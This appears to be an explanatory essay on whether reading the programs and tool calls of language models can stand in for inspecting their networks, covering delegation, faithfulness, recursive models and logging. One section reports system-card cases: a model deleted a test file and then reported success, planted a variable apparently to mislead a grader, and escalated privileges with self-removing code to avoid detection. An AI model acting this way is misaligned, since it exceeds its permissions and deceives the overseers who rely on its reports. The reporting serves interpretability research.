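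In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer had a median rank of 1, both when the model kept its answer and when it followed the tool's wrong result. In Gemma 2 9B, the median rank was 1 when the model kept its answer and 2 when it followed the tool. Answers to unrelated questions had median ranks of 421 in Llama and 538 in Gemma. In both models, the correct answer was therefore still easy to read from the activations when the model was about to give the wrong one.

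The answer sometimes appeared elsewhere in the prompt, which would make a high rank less surprising. After excluding those cases, Varlamov and colleagues still found the answer among the top 20 tokens in 25 of 26 cases where Llama-3.1-8B followed the tool, and in 21 of 24 for Gemma 2 9B.

Qwen2.5-7B gave a very different result, with median ranks in the tens of thousands, close to those for unrelated answers. But the lens also failed in all 66 cases where Qwen2.5-7B kept its own answer and went on to write it. The failure in those cases probably reflects the limits of the lens or the position it was applied to, so the median ranks don't show that the tool result displaced the model's answer.

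As in the 491 case, Llama and Gemma had an internal answer and a conflicting tool result present together, but here the models usually gave the tool's result. The findings don't show what determines which one a model gives. The rank was 1 both when Llama-3.1-8B kept its own answer and when it didn't, so rank can't explain the difference, and Varlamov and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism.

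They tried to influence the outcome directly in an earlier experiment on a previous version of the benchmark. They searched for sparse autoencoder features that distinguished cases where a model kept its answer from cases where it followed the tool, then edited these features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, testing 40 cases in each direction.

Steering the models towards the tool's answer was much easier than steering them away from it. In Gemma 2 9B, one edit raised the share of cases in which the model followed the tool from 3% to 28%. Each edit at the last token of the prompt restored the model's own answer in at most another 5% of cases. Stronger edits stopped the models from following the tool in up to 35% of cases, but the models then usually gave a third answer instead of their own.

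What the features represent may explain this. Those linked to keeping an answer included features for words of contrast, incorrectness and evidence, while those linked to following the tool involved quoting and online search. Only 5 of the 80 features the researchers examined by hand concerned particular people or facts. The edits could therefore make a model more or less likely to copy the tool's result, but they contained almost no information about which answer to give instead. Varlamov and colleagues also point out that the tool result stays in the context, so the network can read it again at every step of the response.

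Editing the activations on the tool result itself at high strengths made Gemma 2 9B stop following the tool altogether, and about a third of its responses broke down. Some of the others attributed the model's own answer to the tool. One contained the words "the tool output states Grace Kelly" when the tool had returned a different name. The false report of 491 looks similar but probably had a different cause. The edit had damaged Gemma's representation of the tool result. In Opus 4.6, the feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the result, so the network had read it correctly.

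## Can the program be read in place of the network?

When a model delegates a calculation to an interpreter, the steps run outside the network, but they follow from a program that anyone can read. This is the basis of the argument that delegation makes AI systems easier to inspect. If code performs more of the computation, there is less to explain with probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs.

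Lindsey and colleagues could only estimate how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, but a programmer can find out exactly how Python gets from `pow(7, 222, 1000)` to 49. Writing the repeated squaring as a loop and printing the remainder after each step recovers the seven values that the interpreter discarded, and they are the same on any computer that runs Python.

Code has this advantage because a programming language has a defined meaning. If two readers disagree about a line, they can run it. A debugger can record an execution trace, which lists the operations and variable values in order, and each value follows from earlier ones by a known rule. Programmers also have decades of experience with tests and automatic checks, most of which work the same way on programs written by a model.

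### Programs as reasoning

In PAL, Gao and colleagues had a model write its reasoning steps as Python. For a problem in which Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program sets `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` and `money_left = money_initial - money_spent`. The worked examples in the prompt contained no final answers, so the model left the interpreter to compute the answer. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 72.0% this way and 65.6% by reasoning in words. When it wrote similar code but also had to work out the output itself, it solved only 23.2%.

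Gao and colleagues mainly wanted better answers. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a similar design to make models more interpretable. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee this. In one GSM8K example, a model's final answer was 0, a number that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. In their method, a model translates a question Q into a chain C, which combines English comments with code, and a deterministic solver runs the code, C_SL, to get the answer A:

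C ∼ π_θ(· | Q)

A = Solver(C_SL)

The weights θ don't appear in the second line, so the code fully accounts for the step from C to A. With Codex, this method did better than written reasoning on nine of ten benchmarks. On questions about family relationships, for example, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.9%. The exception was StrategyQA, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 63.0%. Its questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", depend more on knowledge than on calculation.

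The guarantee of faithfulness doesn't cover the translation from Q to C, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledge is still opaque. By their definition, `print(49)` is a perfectly faithful explanation of the output 49, although it doesn't show where the number came from. Their main experiments also didn't require the comments to match the code, so a comment could describe one calculation while the code did another.

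Variable names have the same weakness. When Gao and colleagues replaced the names in their prompts with single letters, the share of problems solved fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, and adding comments raised it to 69.0%. Names and comments help both the network and human readers, but the interpreter ignores them, and only the operations determine the output. The drop must therefore have come from the network writing worse programs.

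The guarantee also requires that the solver's output is the final answer. In current systems the model usually reads the output and writes the answer itself, which is how Claude Opus 4.6 could report 491 after the tool returned 492. The model may also write several programs, in which case a reader has to work out which of them the answer depends on. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that stronger models more often check intermediate results and revise unsuccessful attempts.

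### A correct run of the wrong program

One example question in PAL lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program stores the vegetables with their counts, then adds the counts to get 7. The interpreter does the addition, but whoever writes the program has to decide what counts as a vegetable. If a model left out the cauliflower, the program would run without an error and return 6.

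*Logic-LM* (2023) describes an early system in which a model translates logic problems for a solver, and says the system's reasoning is faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. "Faithful" here means faithful to the question, whereas Lyu and colleagues' code is faithful to the computation even if the translation is wrong. Running the code guarantees only faithfulness to the computation. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, lists the consistency of the translation among the main open challenges.

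The GSM8K results give a rough idea of how often translation fails. Python's arithmetic is reliable, so apart from any errors in the benchmark's own answers, nearly all of the 28% of problems that Codex got wrong with PAL must have had programs that failed to run or encoded the wrong calculation. With GPT-4, Lyu and colleagues reached at least 95% accuracy on four of five sets of word problems, so such errors affected at most 5% of the problems in each of those four sets.

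These figures don't identify programs that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. To find them, Lyu and colleagues paid crowd workers to check chains that had led to correct answers. The workers judged more than 90% of the chains fully correct for word problems, robot planning and sports questions, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA, where the yes-or-no questions are easy to answer correctly by chance. One chain reached the correct conclusion that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

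The workers also made mistakes. Lyu and colleagues reviewed the chains that workers had marked as wrong and found that 8.3% of the complaints were unjustified for StrategyQA, 41.7% for date problems and 100% for family relationships. Some workers wrongly believed that the code misused a Python library for dates. Because code has a defined meaning, readers can settle such disagreements, but they can still misread it.

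*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) reports more recent rates. Its method, ARGOS, uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to supply missing commonsense facts to a logic solver. The developers manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers and found it sound in 72% of cases for ordinary written reasoning and 85% for ARGOS. When the solver itself reached the answer, the added facts were always correct. In those cases, however, the developers checked only the added facts, so they could have missed an error in the translation of the original problem.

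Researchers usually separate programs that fail to run from programs that run but encode the wrong problem. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows this convention, reporting the share of programs that run and the share of those that give the right answer. A solver's error messages help mainly with the failures to run. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) measures the remaining problem in planning tasks, where a model describes the available actions in a formal language and a planner looks for a sequence that reaches the goal:

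Gap = Solvability − Faithful Success

Solvability is the share of tasks where the planner can use the model's specification. Faithful success also requires the specification to match the task. When a model revised its specifications using the planner's messages, solvability rose but faithful success stayed much lower, because the repairs often fixed syntax or types without preserving what the actions do. For example, a specification might add a package to its new location without removing it from the old one. The planner would accept this and could use one package for two deliveries.

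The study also included a judge model trained to recognise faithful specifications. The judge did best on block-stacking puzzles and less well on transport and robot-gripper tasks, where subtle errors in the actions can still pass the solver's checks.

Formal mathematics has the same problem. In a language such as Lean, a proof checker verifies the proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the original problem. *ProofFlow* (2025) found that most of the code it produced when translating proofs was syntactically correct, and that the remaining failures were mostly differences in meaning. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reviewed a widely used set of competition problems and found formal statements that were easier than the originals, so a model could get full credit for proving an easier statement. Some omitted part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative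 numbers instead of all real numbers.

*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes a mistranslated textbook exercise, which asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never a whole number. In the reference translation into a formal statement, the sum instead equals n/(n + 2). This is between 0 and 1 for any positive n, so it obviously isn't a whole number, and proving the formal statement would not solve the exercise. The mistake survived even though researchers grade models against this translation. Anyone who compares the two statements can see the mistake, which would be much harder if the translation existed only in a network's activations.

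### Short programs can be hard to predict

Even a reader who understands every line of a program may not know what it will do. This one takes a positive whole number:

```python
def steps(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
        count += 1
    return count
```

The function `steps` halves a number if it's even, and triples it and adds one if it's odd, until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and starting from 28 takes 18, but starting from 27 takes 111 and goes as high as 9,232. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Computers have confirmed this for all numbers up to at least 2⁶⁸, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether `steps` returns a result for every positive input.

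Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what programs can determine about other programs. It concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, such as returning the correct hash for every string. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always correctly determine whether it has the property.

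To see why, suppose such an algorithm existed for a property P. Assume that a program that never returns anything lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let g be a program that has P. For any program M and any input w, we can write a new program that takes an input x, runs M on w, and then returns g(x). If M stops on w, the new program gives the same outputs as g and so has P. If M runs forever, the new program never returns anything and so lacks P. Testing the new program for P would therefore determine whether M stops on w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

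Rice's theorem doesn't imply that any particular program is impossible to analyse. A loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to 10,000, for example, clearly stops. The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it imports a networking library, or to whether a program stops within a million steps, which a checker can find out by running it. A checker can be useful even if it sometimes answers "unknown". The Collatz conjecture is a single open question that somebody may yet settle, not a consequence of Rice's theorem.

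None of this makes a network easier to inspect than code. A forward pass always ends after a fixed number of operations, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, but nobody can test a network on every possible context either.

This uncertainty doesn't apply to a run that has already finished. Once `steps(27)` has returned 111, its execution trace shows every step. Reading code is therefore a much better substitute for interpretability when a model runs a program once to answer a question than when it writes software that people will keep using on new inputs.

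### A proof that nobody can read

A complete trace can still be too long to understand. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

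They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. With xₙ true if n is red, each triple contributes two conditions:

x_a or x_b or x_c

not x_a or not x_b or not x_c

For each triple, the first condition prevents all three numbers from being blue, and the second prevents them from all being red. A few lines of Python can produce the full list of conditions, and a reader can easily check that they express the problem. But there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. Even with methods that rule out huge groups of colourings at once, the solver needed about two days on 800 processor cores.

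For 7,824, the solver's result is a list of colours that anyone can verify in moments. For 7,825, it is a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which would take more than 120,000 years to read at 50 characters a second. The researchers verified the proof with a separate program and published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which others can reconstruct it.

The proof shows that the answer is correct but gives no reason a person could grasp. The number 7,825 forms triples with 625 and 7,800, with 5,180 and 5,865, and with several other pairs. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, at least one of these pairs is entirely red and another entirely blue, so 7,825 cannot be either colour. Nobody has found a short explanation of why this always happens.

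If a model delegated this problem to a solver, checking the proof would be enough to trust the result, even if nobody understood the model or the proof. That is an advantage over an unsupported answer from a network, but it applies only when somebody can state exactly what a correct answer is, which isn't possible for many everyday requests.

### Programs that train a network

Suppose a company asks a model to predict which customers will cancel their subscriptions, and provides a table with 20 numbers for each past customer. The model might write:

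`MLPClassifier(hidden_layer_sizes=(100, 100)).fit(X, y)`

This line uses the Python library scikit-learn to train a small neural network, which then makes the predictions. With 20 inputs and one output, the new network has 2,100 + 10,100 + 101 = 12,301 adjustable numbers, none of which appear in the line. An execution trace could include every change to these numbers during training and still not usefully explain why one customer got a cancellation probability of 83%.

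Researchers could apply interpretability methods to the network that made the predictions, but only if the program saved it, since the interpreter may discard its variables when the session ends. Running the code again may not produce the same network, because training starts from random values that differ between runs unless the program fixes them.

The model could instead have written `DecisionTreeClassifier(max_depth=3).fit(X, y)`. This produces a decision tree that reaches each prediction through at most three yes-or-no questions, and a reader can follow all of it. Both requests are one line of clear Python, so the readability of a request is weak evidence of how readable its result will be. The model's own network determines which line it writes, and therefore how readable the decisive computation is.

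### Better answers, thinner arguments

Access to code can also change the reasoning that a model writes around the program. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied what they call tool-induced myopia, in which a model relies on what the tool can compute and leaves out the reasoning that would justify its answer. For example, a model asked for the minimum of an expression might try many inputs and give the smallest result, without proving that no other input gives a smaller one.

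Such checks can miss exceptions. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a loop over those values would find no exception. For n = 40, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. By contrast, the loop in Lin and Xu's polygon problem covered every pair in the question, so it didn't need an extra argument to show that the search was complete.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged Python helpful but not sufficient. They used 1,000 of them to test seven models with and without a code interpreter. Their measures of reasoning, unlike accuracy, cover only solutions with a correct final answer. The table shows the share of steps in a reference solution that the model left out, and how often GPT-5 preferred the solution written without Python because it had fewer errors.

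| Model | Correct answers, without → with Python | Missing steps, without → with Python | Judge prefers the solution without Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 52.7% |
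| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 41.3% |

On average, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, while the share of missing steps rose from 46.2% to 48.8%. The judge preferred the solutions without Python for five of the seven models. The exceptions, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, also improved most in accuracy. The judge preferred the solutions with Python for Claude Opus 4 as strongly as it preferred those without Python for GPT-4.1-mini.

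A separate model trained to score individual steps gave six of the seven models lower scores with Python, and the average fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. About half of this drop came from Claude Opus 4, so the two measures give conflicting results for that model. The step scores also seem unreliable for comparing models. GPT-4.1-mini scored highest and GPT-5 lowest, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems.

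The missing steps can be interpreted another way. A valid solution that uses computation will skip some steps of a reference solution that doesn't, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can penalise solutions that take a different approach. Also, if Python helps a model solve harder problems, more of its correct solutions will be to those problems, which alone could raise the share of missing steps.

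The judge found fewer arithmetic errors with Python but more logical errors, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies. The gap between solutions with and without Python generally widened as models made more tool calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on the tool, but models may just make more calls on harder problems. The researchers found no link between code complexity and reasoning quality, so a short, simple program does not show that the argument is complete.

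They also examined by hand 70 solutions that the automatic measures had flagged as the most suspicious, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3%. The rate among all solutions is probably much lower. GPT-5 tended to substitute code output for a derivation without comment, while weaker models often included a warning sign such as "one numerically finds".

Two methods recovered some of the missing reasoning. When GPT-4.1 was told to treat code only as a source of hints, the judge preferred its new solutions to its earlier ones with Python 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. When it was fine-tuned to prefer solutions with fuller reasoning, the judge preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time and accuracy rose to 27.6%. Step scores fell slightly with both methods, from 85.9% to about 83%.

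These measurements concern written arguments, so they don't show whether the networks did less reasoning internally. A model might have a good reason for limiting a search to certain values but not write it down. Neither the program nor the transcript would then contain that reason, and researchers could look for it only in the activations.

### What a program does and why the model wrote it

Code can reveal what a model's own report leaves out. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a training task in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file. It then reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention deleting the file. Anyone who read its commands would have found the deletion without looking at the activations.

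A program's purpose is harder to determine from its code. In the macro task described earlier, Anthropic's descriptions of the activations suggested that the unused variable `No_macro_used=True` was meant to mislead a grader. Neither the code nor the written reasoning suggested this.

A comment can also give a misleading reason for the code. An earlier version of the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. It designed this code to disable itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later comparisons between files clean. According to Anthropic, this reason was technically plausible, but one description of the activations read "cleanup to avoid detection", and features related to strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the cleanup commands.

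A reader of the code could see that it disabled itself, but not which reason led the model to write it that way. The descriptions don't establish the reason either, since they can contain false details and the model might have represented both reasons. For the unused variable, Anthropic didn't test whether the apparent awareness of a grader affected what the model wrote. Researchers could test this by suppressing that representation while the model writes the script and checking whether the variable still appears.

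## What if the tool is another model, or its intermediate results never come back?

Reading a program works well when ordinary code does all the delegated work. But a program can also send text to a second language model and use the reply, so one of its steps is again a computation inside a network. Or it can process large amounts of data and return only a summary to the model that wrote it. In either case, the first network's activations are less useful for explaining the outcome. Some recent systems do both.

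### When the tool is a called model

Suppose a network with weights θ writes a request r. A called model with weights φ reads r together with its own instructions s and writes a reply a, which the software adds to the first model's context:

r ∼ π_θ(· | x)

a ∼ π_φ(· | s, r)

y ∼ π_θ(· | a, r, x)

This is the usual tool loop with a network in place of the interpreter. Activations exist for all three lines, but those for the second line come from a separate run, and only text passes between the two networks. As with an interpreter, an attribution graph for the answer y stops at the tokens of the reply, but a second graph could trace those tokens back through the called model to the request. The called model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so sending the same request again may produce a different reply.

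How much a researcher can inspect depends on which model is called. The simplest case is an open model calling another copy of itself. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, used Qwen3-8B both as the orchestrator, which plans and delegates the work, and as the sub-agents. The sub-agents had separate instructions for searching the web, writing and running Python, and reading files. A researcher can record activations in every call and apply a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen3-8B to all of them. The probe or autoencoder would still need testing in each role, because instructions can change a network's behaviour drastically, as the formatting template did in Gong and colleagues' experiments.

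The called model may instead be a different open model. Żywot and colleagues also combined Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers can record activations in all of these models, but a direction that represents a concept in one has no fixed counterpart in another. Researchers therefore need separate probes and features for each model, and have to match them by what they seem to mean.

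If the called model is closed to outside researchers, they see the request, the reply and whatever else the provider chooses to share. They can vary the request and see how the reply changes, but only the provider can record or edit the model's activations.

Some evidence suggests that the first network, the orchestrator, is the best one to study first. On GAIA, a set of questions for assistants that use tools, the 8-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 23.0% with the smallest sub-agents and 23.6% with the largest when it reasoned in writing first. Without the search sub-agent, it scored 13.3%. So the system needed search results, but the size of the network that fetched them hardly mattered. These are averages, and a sub-agent can still determine the answer to a particular question. On AIME problems, the orchestrator made no tool calls when it reasoned first, so its own text and activations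 covered the whole solution even though sub-agents were available.

### How a wrong value reached the final answer

In one failure that Żywot and colleagues describe, Qwen3-8B used the correct value of an identifier and answered the question correctly when it had no tools. With tools, the search sub-agent returned an incorrect value, the code sub-agent used it in a calculation, and the system gave the wrong result as its answer.

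The wrong value could have come from a web page, or the search sub-agent could have misread a page that had the right one. The published account doesn't show which happened, but a saved copy of the search results would, without any need for activations. If the page had the right value, the next step would be to examine the search sub-agent's activations from when it wrote its reply.

The orchestrator works from a brief summary of each completed step, so it may have received the wrong identifier without the text around it. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on the tool and too little on its own knowledge. They base this on comparing final answers with and without tools, which doesn't show whether the correct value was present in the orchestrator's activations when it passed on the wrong one. The correct value may have been present, since the activations of two of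 the small models that Varlamov and colleagues tested usually contained the correct answer.

The code sub-agent had the same weights as the orchestrator, and so the same stored knowledge, but it received only a short task description. If that description gave the identifier as a plain number, nothing in the sub-agent's context would have prompted it to recall a different one. Its program could have been correct, and an execution trace would then show a valid calculation on a wrong input.

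Searches can also fail without returning a wrong value. On one question about an obscure historical fact, every query came back empty and the system gave no answer, although the model had answered correctly from memory. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, giving the model sub-agents lowered its accuracy from 44.9% to 42.4%, a net loss of about five questions. When the orchestrator reasoned in writing, accuracy rose to 58.6% and tool calls fell from 72 to 5.

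### Programs that keep results out of the context

The ordinary tool loop gets expensive when a task needs dozens of calls or the results are long, because the model has to read every result. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that makes the calls and processes their results. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the documentation for this feature in Claude, describes five steps:

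1. Claude writes Python code in which the available tools appear as functions.
2. The code starts running in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers.
3. When the code calls a tool, it pauses, and the developer's software receives the request.
4. The developer's software returns the result to the code, which continues. The result does not enter Claude's context. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for every call.
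5. When the code finishes, Claude receives its final output and continues its response.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 expense items would enter the context, and Claude would have to add them up itself. With programmatic calling, a short program does the sums and prints the names, spending and limits of the two or three people who overspent.

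The savings that Anthropic reports vary widely.

| Setting | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Example of an agent with many connected tools | 150,000 tokens reduced to 2,000 (98.7%) |
| Complex research tasks | 43,588 tokens reduced to 27,297 on average (37%) |
| Project-management benchmark with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens, same accuracy |
| Web research benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens, performance 11% higher on average |
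| Customer-service benchmark with one or two calls per turn | Cost about 8% higher, same scores |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a 2025 article about a standard for connecting models to tools. The figure mainly covers tool descriptions, which the model can load when needed instead of reading them all in advance, so it is little help in estimating how much data a program keeps out of the context. Billed tokens don't directly measure this either, because a provider counts the existing context again each time the model resumes. A program that replaces 20 separate calls therefore reduces the bill even if the model eventually reads all the same data.

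Developers sometimes keep data out of the model's context on purpose. Anthropic points out that a program can copy customers' contact details from a spreadsheet to a sales database without the model reading them. Data may also stay out of the context without the developer having planned it. Anthropic's web search tool can filter its results with code before they reach the context, and Anthropic sets up the code execution automatically. Anthropic considers programmatic calling less useful when the model should reason about all the intermediate results, but someone has to recognise those cases in advance.

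### Ten thousand labels and one number

Suppose a company asks a model how many of its 10,000 customer reviews report a safety problem. No keyword search could answer this reliably, so the model writes a program that sends each review to a called model:

```python
count = 0
for review in load_reviews():
    reply = ask_model("Does this report a safety problem? "
                      "Answer yes or no.\n" + review)
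    if reply == "yes":
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The program prints 640, and this number is all that the first network receives. It never receives:

- the reviews, unless the model wrote other code to print some of them;
- the labels, or which review each one belongs to;
- the called model's activations, or any reasoning it wrote before its replies;
- what happened inside the program, such as a reply of "Yes." with a capital letter and a full stop, which this code would treat as a no.

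The count can take 10,001 values, so it carries at most log₂(10,001), or about 13.3, bits of information. The labels can carry up to 10,000 bits. A probe on the first network's activations therefore can't determine whether the called model labelled a particular review correctly, unless the network learned about that review in some other way.

A wrong count can also look plausible. Let N₁ be the number of reviews that really report a safety problem and N₀ the number that don't. If the called model misses a share m of the first group and wrongly flags a share f of the second, the expected count is

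N₁(1 − m) + N₀ f

With 500 real reports, m = 10% and f = 2%, the total is 450 + 190 = 640. The called model is right about 97.6% of the reviews, but the total is 28% too high.

If the company saved the labels, someone could easily find this error by reading 100 of the reviews marked "yes", since about 30 of them would be wrong. If the called model is open, researchers could then study its activations on those reviews. They might find, for example, that the model responds to the word "burn" in complaints about spicy food. They would need to select the cases first, because 10,000 calls of 100 tokens each produce activations for a million tokens. That is about a hundred times as many as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider practical for their written descriptions of activations.

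### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combine both arrangements in one system. They wanted language models to handle inputs far longer than their context allows. In their design, the user's prompt P is a variable in a Python session, and the main model, called the root, doesn't read it directly. The root initially gets only a short description, such as the prompt's length and its first few words. It then works in a loop:

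```
state = Python session with P and a function for calling a model
history = short description of state
repeat:
    code = root(history)
    state, printed = run(code, state)
    history = history + code + short description of printed
until state contains a variable called Final
return Final
```

The code can split the prompt into pieces, call a model on each one in a loop, and store the replies in new variables. The root model receives only a shortened version of what the code prints. If the root's context holds K tokens and each turn adds c, it can take at most K/c turns. For example, with GPT-5's input limit of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per turn, the maximum would be 136 turns. But each turn can start any number of calls, so the computation outside the root can grow with the input while the root's own computation stays limited.

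The last line of the algorithm matters most for interpretability. In the ordinary tool loop, the model writes the final answer, so every token of it has activations. Here, the root can return a variable it has never read. In one run, the code assembled a list of 10,731 pairs of user numbers and printed the first five, and the root returned the whole list by giving the variable's name.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the called model. In this table, "code only" means the root could run programs but not call other models. With three levels of calls, called models could run programs and make calls of their own. The OOLONG-Pairs score accounts for both missed and wrong pairs, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

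| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Code only | One level of calls | Three levels of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA, questions about large code repositories | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, research across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG, statistics about unlabelled questions | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
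| OOLONG-Pairs, lists of matching pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, running code accounts for most of the gain, partly because many of the inputs were too long for GPT-5 to read at all. Anyone with the programs could follow much of how the root model narrowed its search. On the two OOLONG tasks, the system has to work out what kind of answer each of thousands of short questions requires, and without other models to call, the programs had to rely on keywords. Calling other models therefore added most on the tasks where ordinary code was a poor substitute for a neural network, which are also the tasks where reading the code explains least. The OOLONG results come from only 50 tasks and the OOLONG-Pairs results from 20, so small differences between columns may be due to chance.

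More levels of calls did not always help. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, accuracy on OOLONG fell from 48.0% with one level to 26.0% with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to syntax errors. This model often wrote code that failed to run, and so did the models it called when they also had to write code.

### What individual runs show

The programs that a root writes can reveal information already stored in its network. In one BrowseComp-Plus run, the question described a fish stew, a town festival named after it and a beauty pageant, without naming any of them. GPT-5's first program searched the documents for "dinengdeng", a Philippine stew, and "Agoo", a town. The answer was the winner of Miss Agoo 2017, so the root had probably guessed the town before it searched any of the 1,000 documents. A called model then read the relevant article and returned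 the winner's name. The root made two more calls to check the name, but neither provided independent evidence, because one reread the same article and the other used only the first one's output.

Code can also show that a correct answer had weak support. In an OOLONG run, Qwen3-Coder had to compare how often two kinds of question occurred among 3,182 questions, and the instructions were not to estimate. One of its counting programs stopped after about 1,000 questions. The final answer was right, so checking it alone would not have revealed the shortcut. LangChain's *Interpreters*, documentation for tools for building AI agents, presents loops as a solution to this problem, because models that issue hundreds of calls one by one tend to cover only a sample, but a loop covers every item only if the model writes it that way.

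In a third run, Qwen3-Coder used the models it called to build a list of pairs, which it stored in a variable in its first turn. It then repeated the work several times and, instead of returning the stored list, wrote out a different answer of its own, which was wrong. This is the reverse of the wrong-identifier case, where a delegated result replaced something the model knew. The activations might show why the root model ignored the list, but only a record of the Python session shows that the list existed.

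Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made up of connected steps. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as the root of a recursive system, and 65.6% when the root also received detailed instructions for dividing up the work. Under these instructions, the root was to do no mathematics itself, send each step to a called model and ask for "ONLY the final value", without a derivation. In this most accurate version, the root's activations could help explain the plan and the checks but not most of the calculations, and the called models' replies left out the reasoning too. With similar instructions but no system for making calls, GPT-5.2's score fell to 28.6%.

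*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design in which a model calls itself without a Python session. When it starts a subproblem, it gets a fresh context, called a frame, and only the answer returns to the frame above. If xₜ is everything generated up to step t, and Π(xₜ) is the part in the active frame, the model chooses its next token as

f_θ(Π(xₜ))

An ordinary model would compute f_θ(xₜ), where xₜ is the complete text. Here, software can save xₜ, but no single forward pass reads all of it. To connect a step in one frame to the final answer, a researcher has to follow the returned answers from frame to frame.

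A recursive language model looks like an ordinary one from the outside, because it takes in text and returns text. *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (Zhang, 2026) mainly argues that the line between a language model and the software around it is blurring. If a provider offered a recursive language model under a single model name, users might not be able to tell how many networks had contributed to an answer. Belrose and Pope's point that developers can inspect every weight would still hold for each network, but the weights would not include the code connecting the networks or the data passing through that code.

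### What the logs can preserve

An investigator can still have access to data that never reaches the first network. In Anthropic's system, each tool request from a running program identifies that program, and the developer's software handles both the request and the result. If the program in the earlier example got the reviews and called the other model through such tools, the company could save every review and every reply. Values that the program computes between calls stay in the container, and Anthropic keeps container data for up to 30 days.

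By default, LangChain's software saves the interpreter's variables at the end of each agent turn. If two programs run in the same turn and the second overwrites a variable, the earlier value is missing from the saved copy. Tool calls made from code currently skip the approval step that developers can require for ordinary calls. A person might approve the program without seeing the individual tool calls it will make, which can depend on data nobody has looked at yet.

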